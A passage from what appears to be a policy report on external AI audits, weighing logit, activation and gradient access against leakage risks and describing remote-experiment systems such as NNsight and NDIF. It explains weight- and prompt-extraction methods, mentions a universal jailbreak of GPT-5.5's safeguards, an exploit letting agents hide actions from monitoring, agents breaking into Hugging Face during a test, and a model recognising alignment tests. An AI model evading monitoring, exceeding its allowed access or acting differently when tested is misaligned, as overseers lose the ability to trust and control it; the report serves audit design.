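| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finding a model's width took from under 2 million queries for ada to under 40 million for each GPT-3.5 model. OpenAI, which had permitted the attacks, confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models.

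In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently reported the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the width was 4,096, because faulty outputs would inflate the count and widths are traditionally powers of two. The second reason is weak, since babbage-002's width of 1,536 is not a power of two. They also guessed that the model used about 7 billion weights, but noted that it could have many more if it used only some of them for each token.

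The attack recovers only the last layer, which in LLaMA 7B has about 131 million weights, or 2 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers and no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last one. Charnock and colleagues still list the attack among the security risks of grey-box access. An auditor who receives full logits could recover the layer from a few thousand sets of them, without the bias trick.

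OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them about the attack. The attack costs about a tenth as much when one query can both set a bias and return log-probabilities, so separating the two makes it more expensive. An attacker can still raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, then infer the logit from the bias needed. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this method would raise the cost for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo from $512 to $16,384. They knew of no attack that would work if providers removed the bias setting altogether.

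Finlayson and colleagues consider the leak useful for auditing. Each model's logits lie in their own d-dimensional space, which works as a signature. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the space stays the same, the developer may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the space changes too, the developer has probably retrained the last layer as well. An auditor could use these differences to check whether the model on sale is still the one it audited, as long as the interface reveals enough logits.

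Logits also carry information about the input. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple asked three open models yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether they contained a blue sphere. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mostly revealed things that affected the answer, such as how blurred the image was. A probe given more of the top logits could also predict the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned.

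### What activations reveal

An auditor can read a model's width and number of layers directly from a full set of activations, because each token has one list of numbers per layer and each list is as long as the model is wide.

Activations can also reveal weights. In the two-input network from the first section, the hidden unit's value before the cut at zero is x1 + x2 − 1.99. This is −1.99 at (0, 0) and −0.99 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so subtracting the first reading from each of the others gives both input weights exactly. After the cut, all three readings are 0 and don't reveal the weights. Unfortunately, the value before the cut is also what led an auditor to the network's hidden flaw. The same method works on large models, which contain many matrix multiplications. Anyone who sees the inputs and outputs of one multiplication, for as many independent inputs as the matrix has columns,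 can solve for the whole matrix.

A calculation this simple works only with both the input and the output of a multiplication. Activations from one layer don't provide both, which is a reason for developers to offer access to one layer instead of all layers.

#### Other people's text

A user's prompt can be reconstructed from its activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard language models, two different prompts almost never produce the same activations at the last token. Billions of comparisons on six models also found no matches. The proof assumes smooth functions, so it doesn't apply to the toy network, where h is 0 for nearly every input.

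Nikolaou and colleagues recover a prompt from left to right, which works because the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point. The attacker tries tokens from the vocabulary in the first position until one reproduces the recorded activations, then moves on to the second position. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes at most 100 million trials, whereas testing whole prompts could take up to 100,000 to the power of 1,000. The attacker needs the activations at every position in some layer and a way to run the model on the candidates. In theory, the activations at the last position would be enough, but Nikolaou and colleagues left finding an efficient way to use them to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a related method that uses gradients and requires the weights.

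An attacker without the weights can recover much of a prompt from its activations. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) names a dishonest third-party auditor as a possible attacker. The auditor submits its own text, records the activations, and trains a second model to translate activations back into words. On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, this attack scored 81.6 out of 100 for matching the original tokens. Another attack in the paper, which uses the weights, scored 86.9 on a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens, using activations from a middle layer of Llama 3 8B.

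Recovering text from activations matters only when the text belongs to someone else. Auditors who run their own prompts already know them, so reversing the activations reveals nothing new, except perhaps the developer's hidden system prompt. The risk arises when an auditor wants activations from real conversations, for example to measure how often a probe raises false alarms on ordinary users.

Goyal and colleagues note that attackers can extract training data through ordinary interfaces, without access to a model's internals. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) treats training data extraction as one of the main kinds of attack on deployed models.

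#### Capabilities a rival could copy

A rival could train a student to reproduce the teacher's activations as well as its text. The student would learn from thousands of numbers per token in addition to the token itself, so it would probably need fewer examples. Full sets of logits should help in the same way, and Finlayson and colleagues cite work that uses them for distillation. Commercial interfaces don't normally return activations, so any estimate of how much they would lower the cost of copying a leading model is a guess.

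### What gradients reveal

If a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, its gradient with respect to the inputs is the list of weights, so a single gradient query reveals the whole model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this to networks with one hidden layer of units that output zero for negative inputs. Milli and colleagues worried that companies could reveal their models by showing customers which inputs mattered most to a decision, since such explanations are often gradients.

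The method works because the gradient stays constant until a hidden unit switches on or off. In the two-input network, the gradient is (1, 0) at (0.25, 0.25) and (101, 100) at (1, 1). The difference, (100, 100), is the hidden unit's two input weights multiplied by its output weight. To find where the unit switches on, the attacker checks the gradient midway between the two points, keeps the half in which it changes, and repeats. The search ends at (0.995, 0.995), where the inputs add up to 1.99. The attacker now has a network that gives the same output as the original for every input. Milli and colleagues' version, for networks whose hidden units have no added constant like the −1.99 here, picks a random line through the input space and finds each unit's switching point along it.

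For a network with h hidden units and d inputs, the number of gradient queries an attacker needs grows as h log h, while an attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of d × h queries. With 100 hidden units and 784 inputs, that is about 460 gradient queries against 78,400 output queries, ignoring constant factors. Fewer gradient queries are needed because each gradient contains d numbers, while each output is a single number.

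Milli and colleagues then tried a cruder approach on image classifiers, training a copy to match the original's outputs and gradients.

| Original model | Gradient queries | Output-only queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One layer, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Small convolutional network, colour photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

For two larger photograph classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of queries only tenfold. When the attacker used the ResNet-18 design to copy VGG11, gradients helped very little.

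Even these larger networks are far smaller than a language model. Size is one reason Carlini and colleagues give for why the methods that rebuild small networks exactly, some of which estimate gradients from outputs, do not scale to language models. Language models also take tokens as inputs, which an attacker can't change by a small amount. They use components other than the simple cut at zero, and their interfaces return numbers with limited precision. An auditor who receives true gradients avoids the token problem, because the developer's software computes the effect of a small change directly, but still faces the other obstacles.

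The number of queries would not be much of an obstacle to recovering a model's weights from its gradients. A model with 65 billion weights and a width of 8,192 returns 8,192 gradient numbers for each input token, so 8,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens would produce about as many numbers as the model has weights. The weights are protected because, by Carlini and colleagues' account, nobody knew how to solve for them. That protection could disappear if someone found a method, and a developer can't take back gradients it has already released.

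The last layer is an exception, because the gradient of a token's logit with respect to the hidden vector is that token's row of W. In the five-token example, D's gradient is (2, 1). One gradient per token therefore gives an attacker all of W exactly, whereas logits alone give it only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix.

Gradients can also reveal text if the developer computed them on private documents. Dong and colleagues list attacks that used gradients to recover training text up to 512 tokens long, on models with up to 7 billion weights.

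### Leakage against audit value

| Access | What it can leak | What stays hidden | Value to an auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | Skills a student model can copy | Architecture and weights | Finds many flaws, but a clean result is weak evidence |
| Raw reasoning | More material for a student, and users' secrets if it comes from real sessions | Architecture and weights | Shows when a model writes that it is being tested |
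| Logits | Width, most information about the last layer, facts about the input | Earlier layers | Finds rare answers with few queries, and improves lie detection |
| Activations | Width, depth, users' text, and any matrix with both sides visible | Other weights, against simple methods | Allows probes, including for unstated awareness of tests |
| Gradients | Small networks in full, and the last layer of large ones | Most of a large model, with the methods described here | Guides the search for inputs that make the model fail |

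Token probabilities seem to offer the best trade-off between usefulness to auditors and risk to developers. They clearly helped Goyal and colleagues' lie detector, and they mainly expose the model's width, which is of little practical use to a rival. Sharing one layer of activations also seems reasonable if the auditor supplies the prompts, because further layers helped that detector much less and each one adds to the developer's risk.

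### Limiting what comes out

Developers can reduce the leak by making outputs less precise, but this helps less than one might expect. When Carlini and colleagues rounded the weights of LLaMA 7B to 8 and then 4 bits, the attack found the same width with the same number of queries. Adding enough noise to the logits stops the attack but makes the outputs somewhat less useful to honest users. The noise has to be the same each time someone repeats a query, or an attacker could average it away.

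Some audits can tolerate noise in the logits. If a dangerous answer has a probability of 0.001, raising or lowering its logit by 1 changes that to about 0.003 or 0.0004. From either figure, the auditor can see that the answer is possible but rare. The same noise would make it much harder to tell whether an update to the model had made a small difference.

Dong and colleagues tried to protect activations by rounding, deleting values at random, adding noise to the input embeddings, and adding noise designed to give a formal privacy guarantee. None of these defenses stopped the attack that works without weights unless the defense made the model much less useful. Averaging gradients didn't stop Milli and colleagues' attack, which worked almost as well when each query returned the average gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input.

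Carlini and colleagues also suggest adding fake dimensions to the last layer and filling them with random numbers. They made GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, appear to have 1,024. This could mislead a thief, but it also puts false data in an auditor's records. The auditor can't easily tell whether the noise is there to protect a secret or to hide a flaw.

Query limits are easier to enforce against auditors than against the public, because the developer knows who the auditors are and they can't open a hundred accounts. A thief needs at least 4,096 sets of logits to determine that a model has a width of 4,096. But the model produces a new set for every token it writes, so 40 answers of 100 tokens would nearly reach that number. It would be better to agree on a fixed list of, say, 200 tokens before the audit and return logits only for those. The table of logits then can't have a rank above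 200, however many queries the auditor sends, and the auditor can still see how close the model came to starting a reply with "Sure".

The strictest option is to return only aggregates. The developer runs the auditor's probe on its own machines and reports how often the probe was right, so the activations never leave. Aggregates can still reveal individual activations. An auditor who gets the average activations for 50 conversations, and then for 49 of the same 50, can calculate those of the missing conversation. An auditor who can choose the probe's weights and see its score for each input can read one activation by setting every other weight to zero, then repeat this for each position to get the rest. The developer can prevent both by requiring large groups that don't overlap and reporting only error rates, but then the auditor can't examine individual mistakes to learn why a probe fails.

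## Developers' objections on security, secrecy and misuse

Besides technical leaks, developers object to deeper access because they fear theft of the whole model, misuse of whatever evaluators see, and the loss of valuable methods to competitors. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Each objection applies more strongly to some kinds of access than to others.

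| Objection | Copy of the weights | Interface to the model | Documents and interviews | Published report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of the model | Yes | Only if it lets someone copy the weights | No | No |
| Misuse | Yes, and nobody can monitor it | Yes, but the developer can monitor it | Yes, for details of safety filters | Until the developer fixes the weaknesses described |
| Staff time and delay | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes, for review |
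| Loss of trade secrets | Yes | For some of the values returned | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge carried to rivals | Little | Little | Yes | No |

### A stolen copy of the weights

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, argues in detail for guarding model weights. It cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who takes the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computers to run it. RAND estimates that running the model costs less than $5 per million tokens. The thief can then use the model unmonitored and fine-tune away its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

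RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including finding an extra, less secure copy, going through a vendor, and using access that the organisation approved. Strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defences against another, so a developer with a perfectly secure data centre could still have its weights stolen from a copy on an auditor's server.

RAND counts at least one and arguably two leaks of leading models, both from copies held by outsiders. Meta had shared LLaMA with approved researchers before it leaked, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral blamed the leak of its model on an employee of an early customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, presumably because it does not count such leaks as theft. This finding is only mildly reassuring, since many of RAND's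 national-security interviewees said that most attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states never became public.

The security objection is a strong argument against giving auditors a copy of the weights, but a much weaker one against letting them compute with the weights, which is all that probes, steering, gradient-guided search and fine-tuning require. RAND notes that most uses of weights don't require reading them in full, and recommends interfaces that make copying difficult.

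Limiting how much data can leave the interface would also help. If an auditor trains a probe on one layer, 8,192 numbers wide, over 150,000 tokens, the download is about 2.5 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A cap of 10 gigabytes would allow four such downloads. For a one-terabyte model, that is only about 1 per cent of the model's size, or 4 per cent of a version compressed to a quarter of the size. The cap would therefore prevent wholesale copying even if someone discovered how to calculate weights from activations or gradients. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some considered them very useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The harm should be smaller in an audit, because one auditor needs far less output than the users of a public service.

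The objection still partly applies to interfaces. RAND's third security level, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, requires any code with access to the weights to offer only simple forms of access. White-box auditors want to run their own experiments, and code that can do anything with the weights can also copy them. So developers have good reason to restrict what auditors' code can do, but not to refuse all computation on the weights.

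Developers also have to decide how many people to trust with a model's weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving access only to people who need it, for as long as they need it. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Adding six evaluators would lengthen the list by a fifth at a company with 30 authorised people, but by 1 per cent at one with 600. A company that gives access to hundreds of its own staff therefore has a weak argument for refusing it to six outsiders.

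### Misuse of models and safety filters

An evaluator with access to a helpful-only model can misuse it without stealing it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack. Details of safety filters could be dangerous for longer, because anyone who learns from them how to get past a filter can still use the method on the public product after the evaluator's access ends.

A successful audit may also produce a working attack. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypassed the safeguards across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built software that applied it automatically over long tasks. If that software leaked, less skilled attackers could use it.

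Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each evaluator's role requires, and records of every file opened and every operation performed. But these records also show the developer the test questions, which weakens the audit.

Developers also have less reason to keep a weakness secret once they have fixed it. In a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, found an exploit that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. It is reasonable to delay publishing such a finding until the weakness is fixed, but someone other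 than the developer should check the fix.

### Staff time and delayed releases

External evaluations take up employees' time, because someone has to set up the evaluators' access, answer their questions and monitor their work. Charnock and colleagues, who raise this objection on developers' behalf, note that few employees may have the right experience and that those who do may be busy. An evaluation lasting 20 business days may also delay a release. If the developer keeps changing the model during that time, the evaluators may describe a version that nobody will use.

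Charnock and colleagues suggest following a common standard, so that the terms don't have to be negotiated each time, and appointing one employee to coordinate the evaluation. They also argue that the benefits of more access may outweigh the burdens because companies already volunteer for outside assessments. This argument isn't convincing, since companies have mostly volunteered for short assessments with limited access, and deeper ones would burden them more.

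Developers cause some of the delay themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood planned to investigate at OpenAI for two days but needed six days over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

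### When the secret is the evidence

A company's methods are harder to protect than its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes these methods as the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that learned two years' worth of another company's methods could match that company's performance with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

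A valuable idea may be short enough to pass on in a conversation or read from a screen, so a cap on downloads would not protect it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge, people and systems into compartments, so that few people understand the whole. This conflicts with the company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues want, because an auditor who sees only one compartment can't judge how the parts work together.

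Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, but they point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers under strict agreements. An AI developer could show its most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on its own premises. The full report could go to the board and sometimes to a regulator, while the public gets a redacted version. This works for secrets that only the auditor needs to see, but less well when readers need the confidential material to judge the auditor's conclusion.

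A developer can disclose important findings from a model's reasoning without publishing the reasoning itself, as OpenAI did after Apollo tested GPT-5.5. Apollo created a situation in which the model understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, which suggested that it was not hiding its abilities. But in 52 per cent of those samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. OpenAI gave Apollo the reasoning and published the percentage, so readers learned why the reassuring result might not be reliable.

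Other evidence is harder to replace with a summary. When the UK institute raised the budget for a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to report the budget, tools and settings they used, subject to security and confidentiality concerns. A developer could use that exception to withhold the budget, and readers could not then tell whether a low score reflected a weak model or a test with too few tokens.

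### Evaluators who work for several companies

Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may inadvertently carry knowledge between companies, since someone who has seen one company solve a problem may ask better questions about it at the next. This can happen without a breach of contract, because evaluators still remember what they learned even if a non-disclosure agreement forbids them from repeating it.

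According to one of Reuters' sources, the measures under discussion in October 2026 included having company employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An organisation could comply fairly easily with a ban on individuals by sending different people to each company, but a ban on whole organisations would be a serious constraint because so few can do the work. METR, for instance, investigated the Hugging Face incident and then began investigating incidents involving Anthropic's models, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, which would address a related risk. Employees who leave to join a rival probably know much more than a visiting evaluator, so restricting only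 evaluators would leave the larger risk of leaks in place.

Observers could also make interviews less useful, because staff may be less frank in front of a colleague. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal will be reluctant to tell evaluators anything they haven't been cleared to share.

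### Who decides what evaluators publish

A published secret, like a stolen copy of the weights, can't be taken back, so a developer has an understandable reason to read an audit report before anyone else does. The dispute is over what the developer may do after reading it.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

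Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

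The right to approve a report lets a developer block an unwelcome conclusion, even if the report contains no secrets. Anthropic would therefore have the most control over evaluators who have not yet built a reputation or a relationship with the company, and who are probably least able to resist. A right to redact is narrower, and readers who know that evidence is missing can allow for it.

The terms of OpenAI's summer pilot did not meet the standard it described to Reuters. CNA reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside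 assessors on 16 November.

Outsiders can rarely compare contract terms because developers usually negotiate a separate contract for each assessment and seldom make it public, as Brundage and colleagues note. Reuters saw one contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly ask for such a clause, but its effect depends on what counts as confidential. If that includes everything an evaluator learns inside the company, the company can veto the publication of almost any finding. OpenAI had a similar right over some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol.

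A contract could protect secrets without going that far. Before the work begins, the two sides could list the protected categories, such as weights, training methods and unfixed weaknesses. The evaluator could mark every redaction and state whether it affected the conclusions, and a regulator or another independent body could read the full version. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter from evaluators calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

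Even so, a developer can influence a report without using its contractual rights. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Better publication terms would not remove that pressure, because evaluators would still need a developer's permission to investigate the next incident.

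## Remote experiments on a model that stays with its owner

A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and still let outsiders experiment on the model by running their experiments and sending back the results. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the general approach its name and defined it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. Anyone can copy published weights, so a developer that releases them loses control over how people use the model. Running the model behind an interface lets people use it without getting the weights.

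Shevlane separates two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what, and how much. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping those limits by altering the model or building their own copy. He describes how Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive answers, published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the final piece of code that produces text. Users needed that code to run the chatbot, but anyone who wrote it or found a substitute online could use the model however they liked.

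An audit makes the second kind of control harder to maintain, because a white-box auditor wants to inspect and alter the model. Shevlane suggested two ways around this. The researcher could upload an analysis tool, and the developer would run it and return the results. Or the interface could give approved researchers deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model.

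### What researchers asked for in 2023

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers to find out which functions such an interface would need. Of the 25 papers that studied how models work inside, none relied on a commercial interface alone. Fourteen used a model the researchers' own organisation had built, nine used open models, and two used a mixture. Seven interviewees, all academics, said the access they could get largely determined which projects they took on.

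Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API", which would add five functions to ordinary querying:

- information about the model, such as which version is answering, its relative size, and how the developer trained it
- logits, and a choice of methods for picking the next token
- old versions that stay available after a new release, so that others can repeat an experiment
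- fine-tuning, with an explanation of what the developer's procedure does
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size or amount of fine-tuning

They left out the ability to read or change a model's internals because they considered it too sensitive while the methods that use it were so new. An auditor with this interface would therefore have grey-box access plus fine-tuning, but couldn't train a probe or steer the model.

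Their paper separates permission to compute with a model's internal values from permission to see them, which makes remote white-box work plausible. A researcher can train a probe without viewing the activations it reads, and can switch off part of a model without knowing what values it held. One interviewee thought researchers could map which parts of a model matter without seeing the values, but another thought any such tool would reveal how many components the model has and how large they are.

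### Sending an experiment to the model

The most developed public system combines NNsight, a free programming library, with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service that runs experiments written with it. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, who describe the system in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), built it for open models, whose weights are public but can be too large for researchers to run themselves. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, takes about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a researcher needs at least eleven 80-gigabyte processors just to hold it. The team surveyed 184 papers and found that 60.6 per cent of those published since February 2023 still studied models that scored below 40 per cent on a standard knowledge test, although much better open models existed.

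Researchers usually attach their own code to a model running on their own machine. With NNsight they write nearly the same code, but the library doesn't run it at first. It records each step as a node in a graph showing which operation feeds which. Links called getters take a value out of the model's computation, and links called setters put one back in. In the two-input network from the first section, a getter could read x1 + x2 − 1.99 and a setter could replace h with 0.01.

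Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Llama 3.1 8B refuses harmful requests more often when it recognises a test. The auditor has 100 prompts that look like tests, 100 that look like ordinary use, and 50 harmful requests. The experiment would go like this:

1. On a laptop, the auditor writes code that reads layer 16's activations at the last token of each of the 200 prompts, averages each group, and subtracts the ordinary average from the test average. The result is a steering vector of 4,096 numbers.
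2. The code then runs each harmful request twice, once unchanged and once with the vector subtracted from layer 16. In both runs it records the probability that the reply begins with "Sure". The auditor marks these 100 probabilities with a command called .save().
3. NNsight turns the code into a graph. The laptop holds only an outline of the model, with the names and sizes of its parts and no weights, which is enough to catch many mistakes before sending anything.
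4. NNsight writes the graph in JSON, a plain-text format for data, and sends it to NDIF with the prompts. NDIF puts the request in a queue.
5. The server runs the model. When it reaches layer 16, it carries out the auditor's operations on the activations and passes the altered values to the next layer. It deletes each intermediate value as soon as no later step needs it.
6. The server stores the 100 saved probabilities and notifies the laptop, which downloads them.

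NNsight can combine all these runs into one request, called a session, so the averages and the vector stay on the server. Downloading layer 16's activations for every token instead would transfer about 160 megabytes for the first 200 prompts alone, assuming 100 tokens a prompt.

If subtracting the vector raises the probability of "Sure", the model may be refusing partly because it recognises tests. Feng and colleagues found in QwQ-32B that recognising a test and refusing overlap, so the auditor would still have to send more graphs to rule out that overlap.

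The system's one logical restriction is that an edit cannot depend on a value the model computes later in the same run, because the graph would then contain a loop. In the toy network, an auditor could set h based on x1 but not on y. An auditor who needs y can get it in one run and use it in the next.

For a larger model, NDIF splits the weights across several processors. Each processor receives the whole graph but holds only its share of the weights. When an operation in the graph uses an activation spread across processors, the server gathers the pieces, applies the operation and splits the result again.

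### Sharing one copy

NDIF loads one copy of each model and runs users' requests on it in turn. An edit lasts only as long as the run, so the next user gets the original model. Users who work with the weights get a copy of them, which prevents anyone from damaging the shared ones.

Users can safely share a model because they send a graph of operations instead of a program. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool for inspecting large models on a remote cluster. Garçon ran whatever code its users wrote, so they could not safely share a model and each needed a separate copy. NNsight covers 217 basic mathematical operations, which users can combine with loops and training steps, so the restriction to graphs only slightly limits researchers.

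Another system, Petals, spreads a model's layers over many people's computers. Users edit activations on their own machines, so the activations must travel to the user and back during every run. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, Petals was about as fast as NDIF when users only ran the model, but much slower when they edited activations. It would also be a poor design for a secret model, because users receive the raw activations whether or not they need them.

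The next table compares NDIF with a dedicated machine. The experiment in the last two rows copies activations from one prompt's run into another's, for a batch of 32 examples.

| Task | Dedicated machine | NDIF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Load Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Run the experiment on the 8B model | 0.33 seconds | 1.00 second |
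| Run the experiment on the 70B model | 1.99 seconds | 2.37 seconds |

NDIF saves time only because the model is already loaded. Once the model is in memory, the dedicated machine is faster at both sizes, so the saving matters little to an auditor who loads the model once and runs thousands of experiments. NDIF's main benefit is that the auditor doesn't need a dedicated machine.

Queues are a bigger problem for auditors than the fraction of a second lost on each run. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated 1 to 100 simultaneous users on the 8B model, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users. A researcher can wait, but an audit team with three working days before a release probably needs its own reserved copy of the model.

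Researchers can use the service for free, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Northeastern University developed it with a computing centre at the University of Illinois, and the US National Science Foundation supports it. In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* listed four models: Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J 6B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Users can also load other open models on demand, including checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). None of the four listed models is close to the leading commercial systems of 2026.

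### Fine-tuning at a distance

Commercial developers accepted remote fine-tuning earlier than remote inspection. When Shevlane wrote, OpenAI was planning to let customers fine-tune GPT-3, and he pointed out that a developer could vet each change before making it. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees complained that they weren't told enough about the algorithm behind fine-tuning services. An auditor who doesn't know how long or how strongly the developer's software trained the model can't tell whether the model still refuses a request because its refusals are robust or because the training was weak.

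NNsight lets the researcher write the training procedure. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example that uses LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The server creates and trains the extra weights, then returns them to the researcher. The researcher chooses the loss function, an ability that Charnock and colleagues reserve for their highest access level. Other systems, such as S-LoRA and Punica, can serve many sets of extra weights from one copy of a model, so a developer could give each auditor a separate fine-tuned version without storing the whole model each time.

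The developer of a closed model would probably keep the add-on on its server and let the auditor query the model with the add-on attached. The auditor would lose little, since the add-on does nothing without the model it was trained with.

### Which operations a developer could allow

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could technically adopt their system, NDIF, while keeping their model weights secret, and encourage them to do so. This is plausible, but the developer of a closed model would have to change NDIF in several ways. As built, it protects the shared model from being altered, but there is little need for it to stop users from reading the weights, which are already public.

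The first difficulty is that the outline on the user's laptop lists the size of every part of the model, which developers of closed models usually keep secret. A developer could instead offer a few numbered points, such as one a third of the way through the model, and hide everything between them. The auditor could then train probes and steer the model at those points, but would have to trust the developer's choice of them.

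A more serious difficulty is that users can combine harmless operations to copy weights. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the user overwrites three of the inputs to one matrix in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which reverses the meaning of the output (from "truth" to "lie", for instance). A user who instead set one of the matrix's inputs to 1 and all the rest to 0 could save the matrix's output, which would be one column of its weights. The matrix has 14,336 columns, and each token in a prompt can reveal one, so fifteen prompts of 1,000 tokens would reveal all 58.7 million weights. The download would be about 117 megabytes, which most caps generous enough for training probes would allow.

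A developer could block this with rules about combinations of operations. A workable set might be:

| What the auditor's graph does | Possible rule for a closed model |
| --- | --- |
| Feeds activations to a probe on the server | Allow at the agreed points |
| Adds a steering vector | Allow at the agreed points, and return text or selected token probabilities |
| Overwrites a component's input and saves its output | Refuse |
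| Saves raw activations | Allow for one layer and the auditor's own prompts, up to a cap |
| Computes gradients | Use them on the server to search for failures, and return only the prompts found |
| Trains an add-on | Allow, and keep the add-on on the server |
| Saves weights | Refuse |

Software can apply rules like these before anything runs, because a graph lists every value it reads, changes and saves. Checking an arbitrary program is much harder. Loops and training steps complicate the check because they may repeat an operation thousands of times on different data, so the developer would also need to limit the total output.

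Under these rules an auditor could use most of the techniques described earlier, including probes, steering, fine-tuning and gradient-guided search. The main exception would be direct analysis of the weights.

### Who sees the auditor's questions

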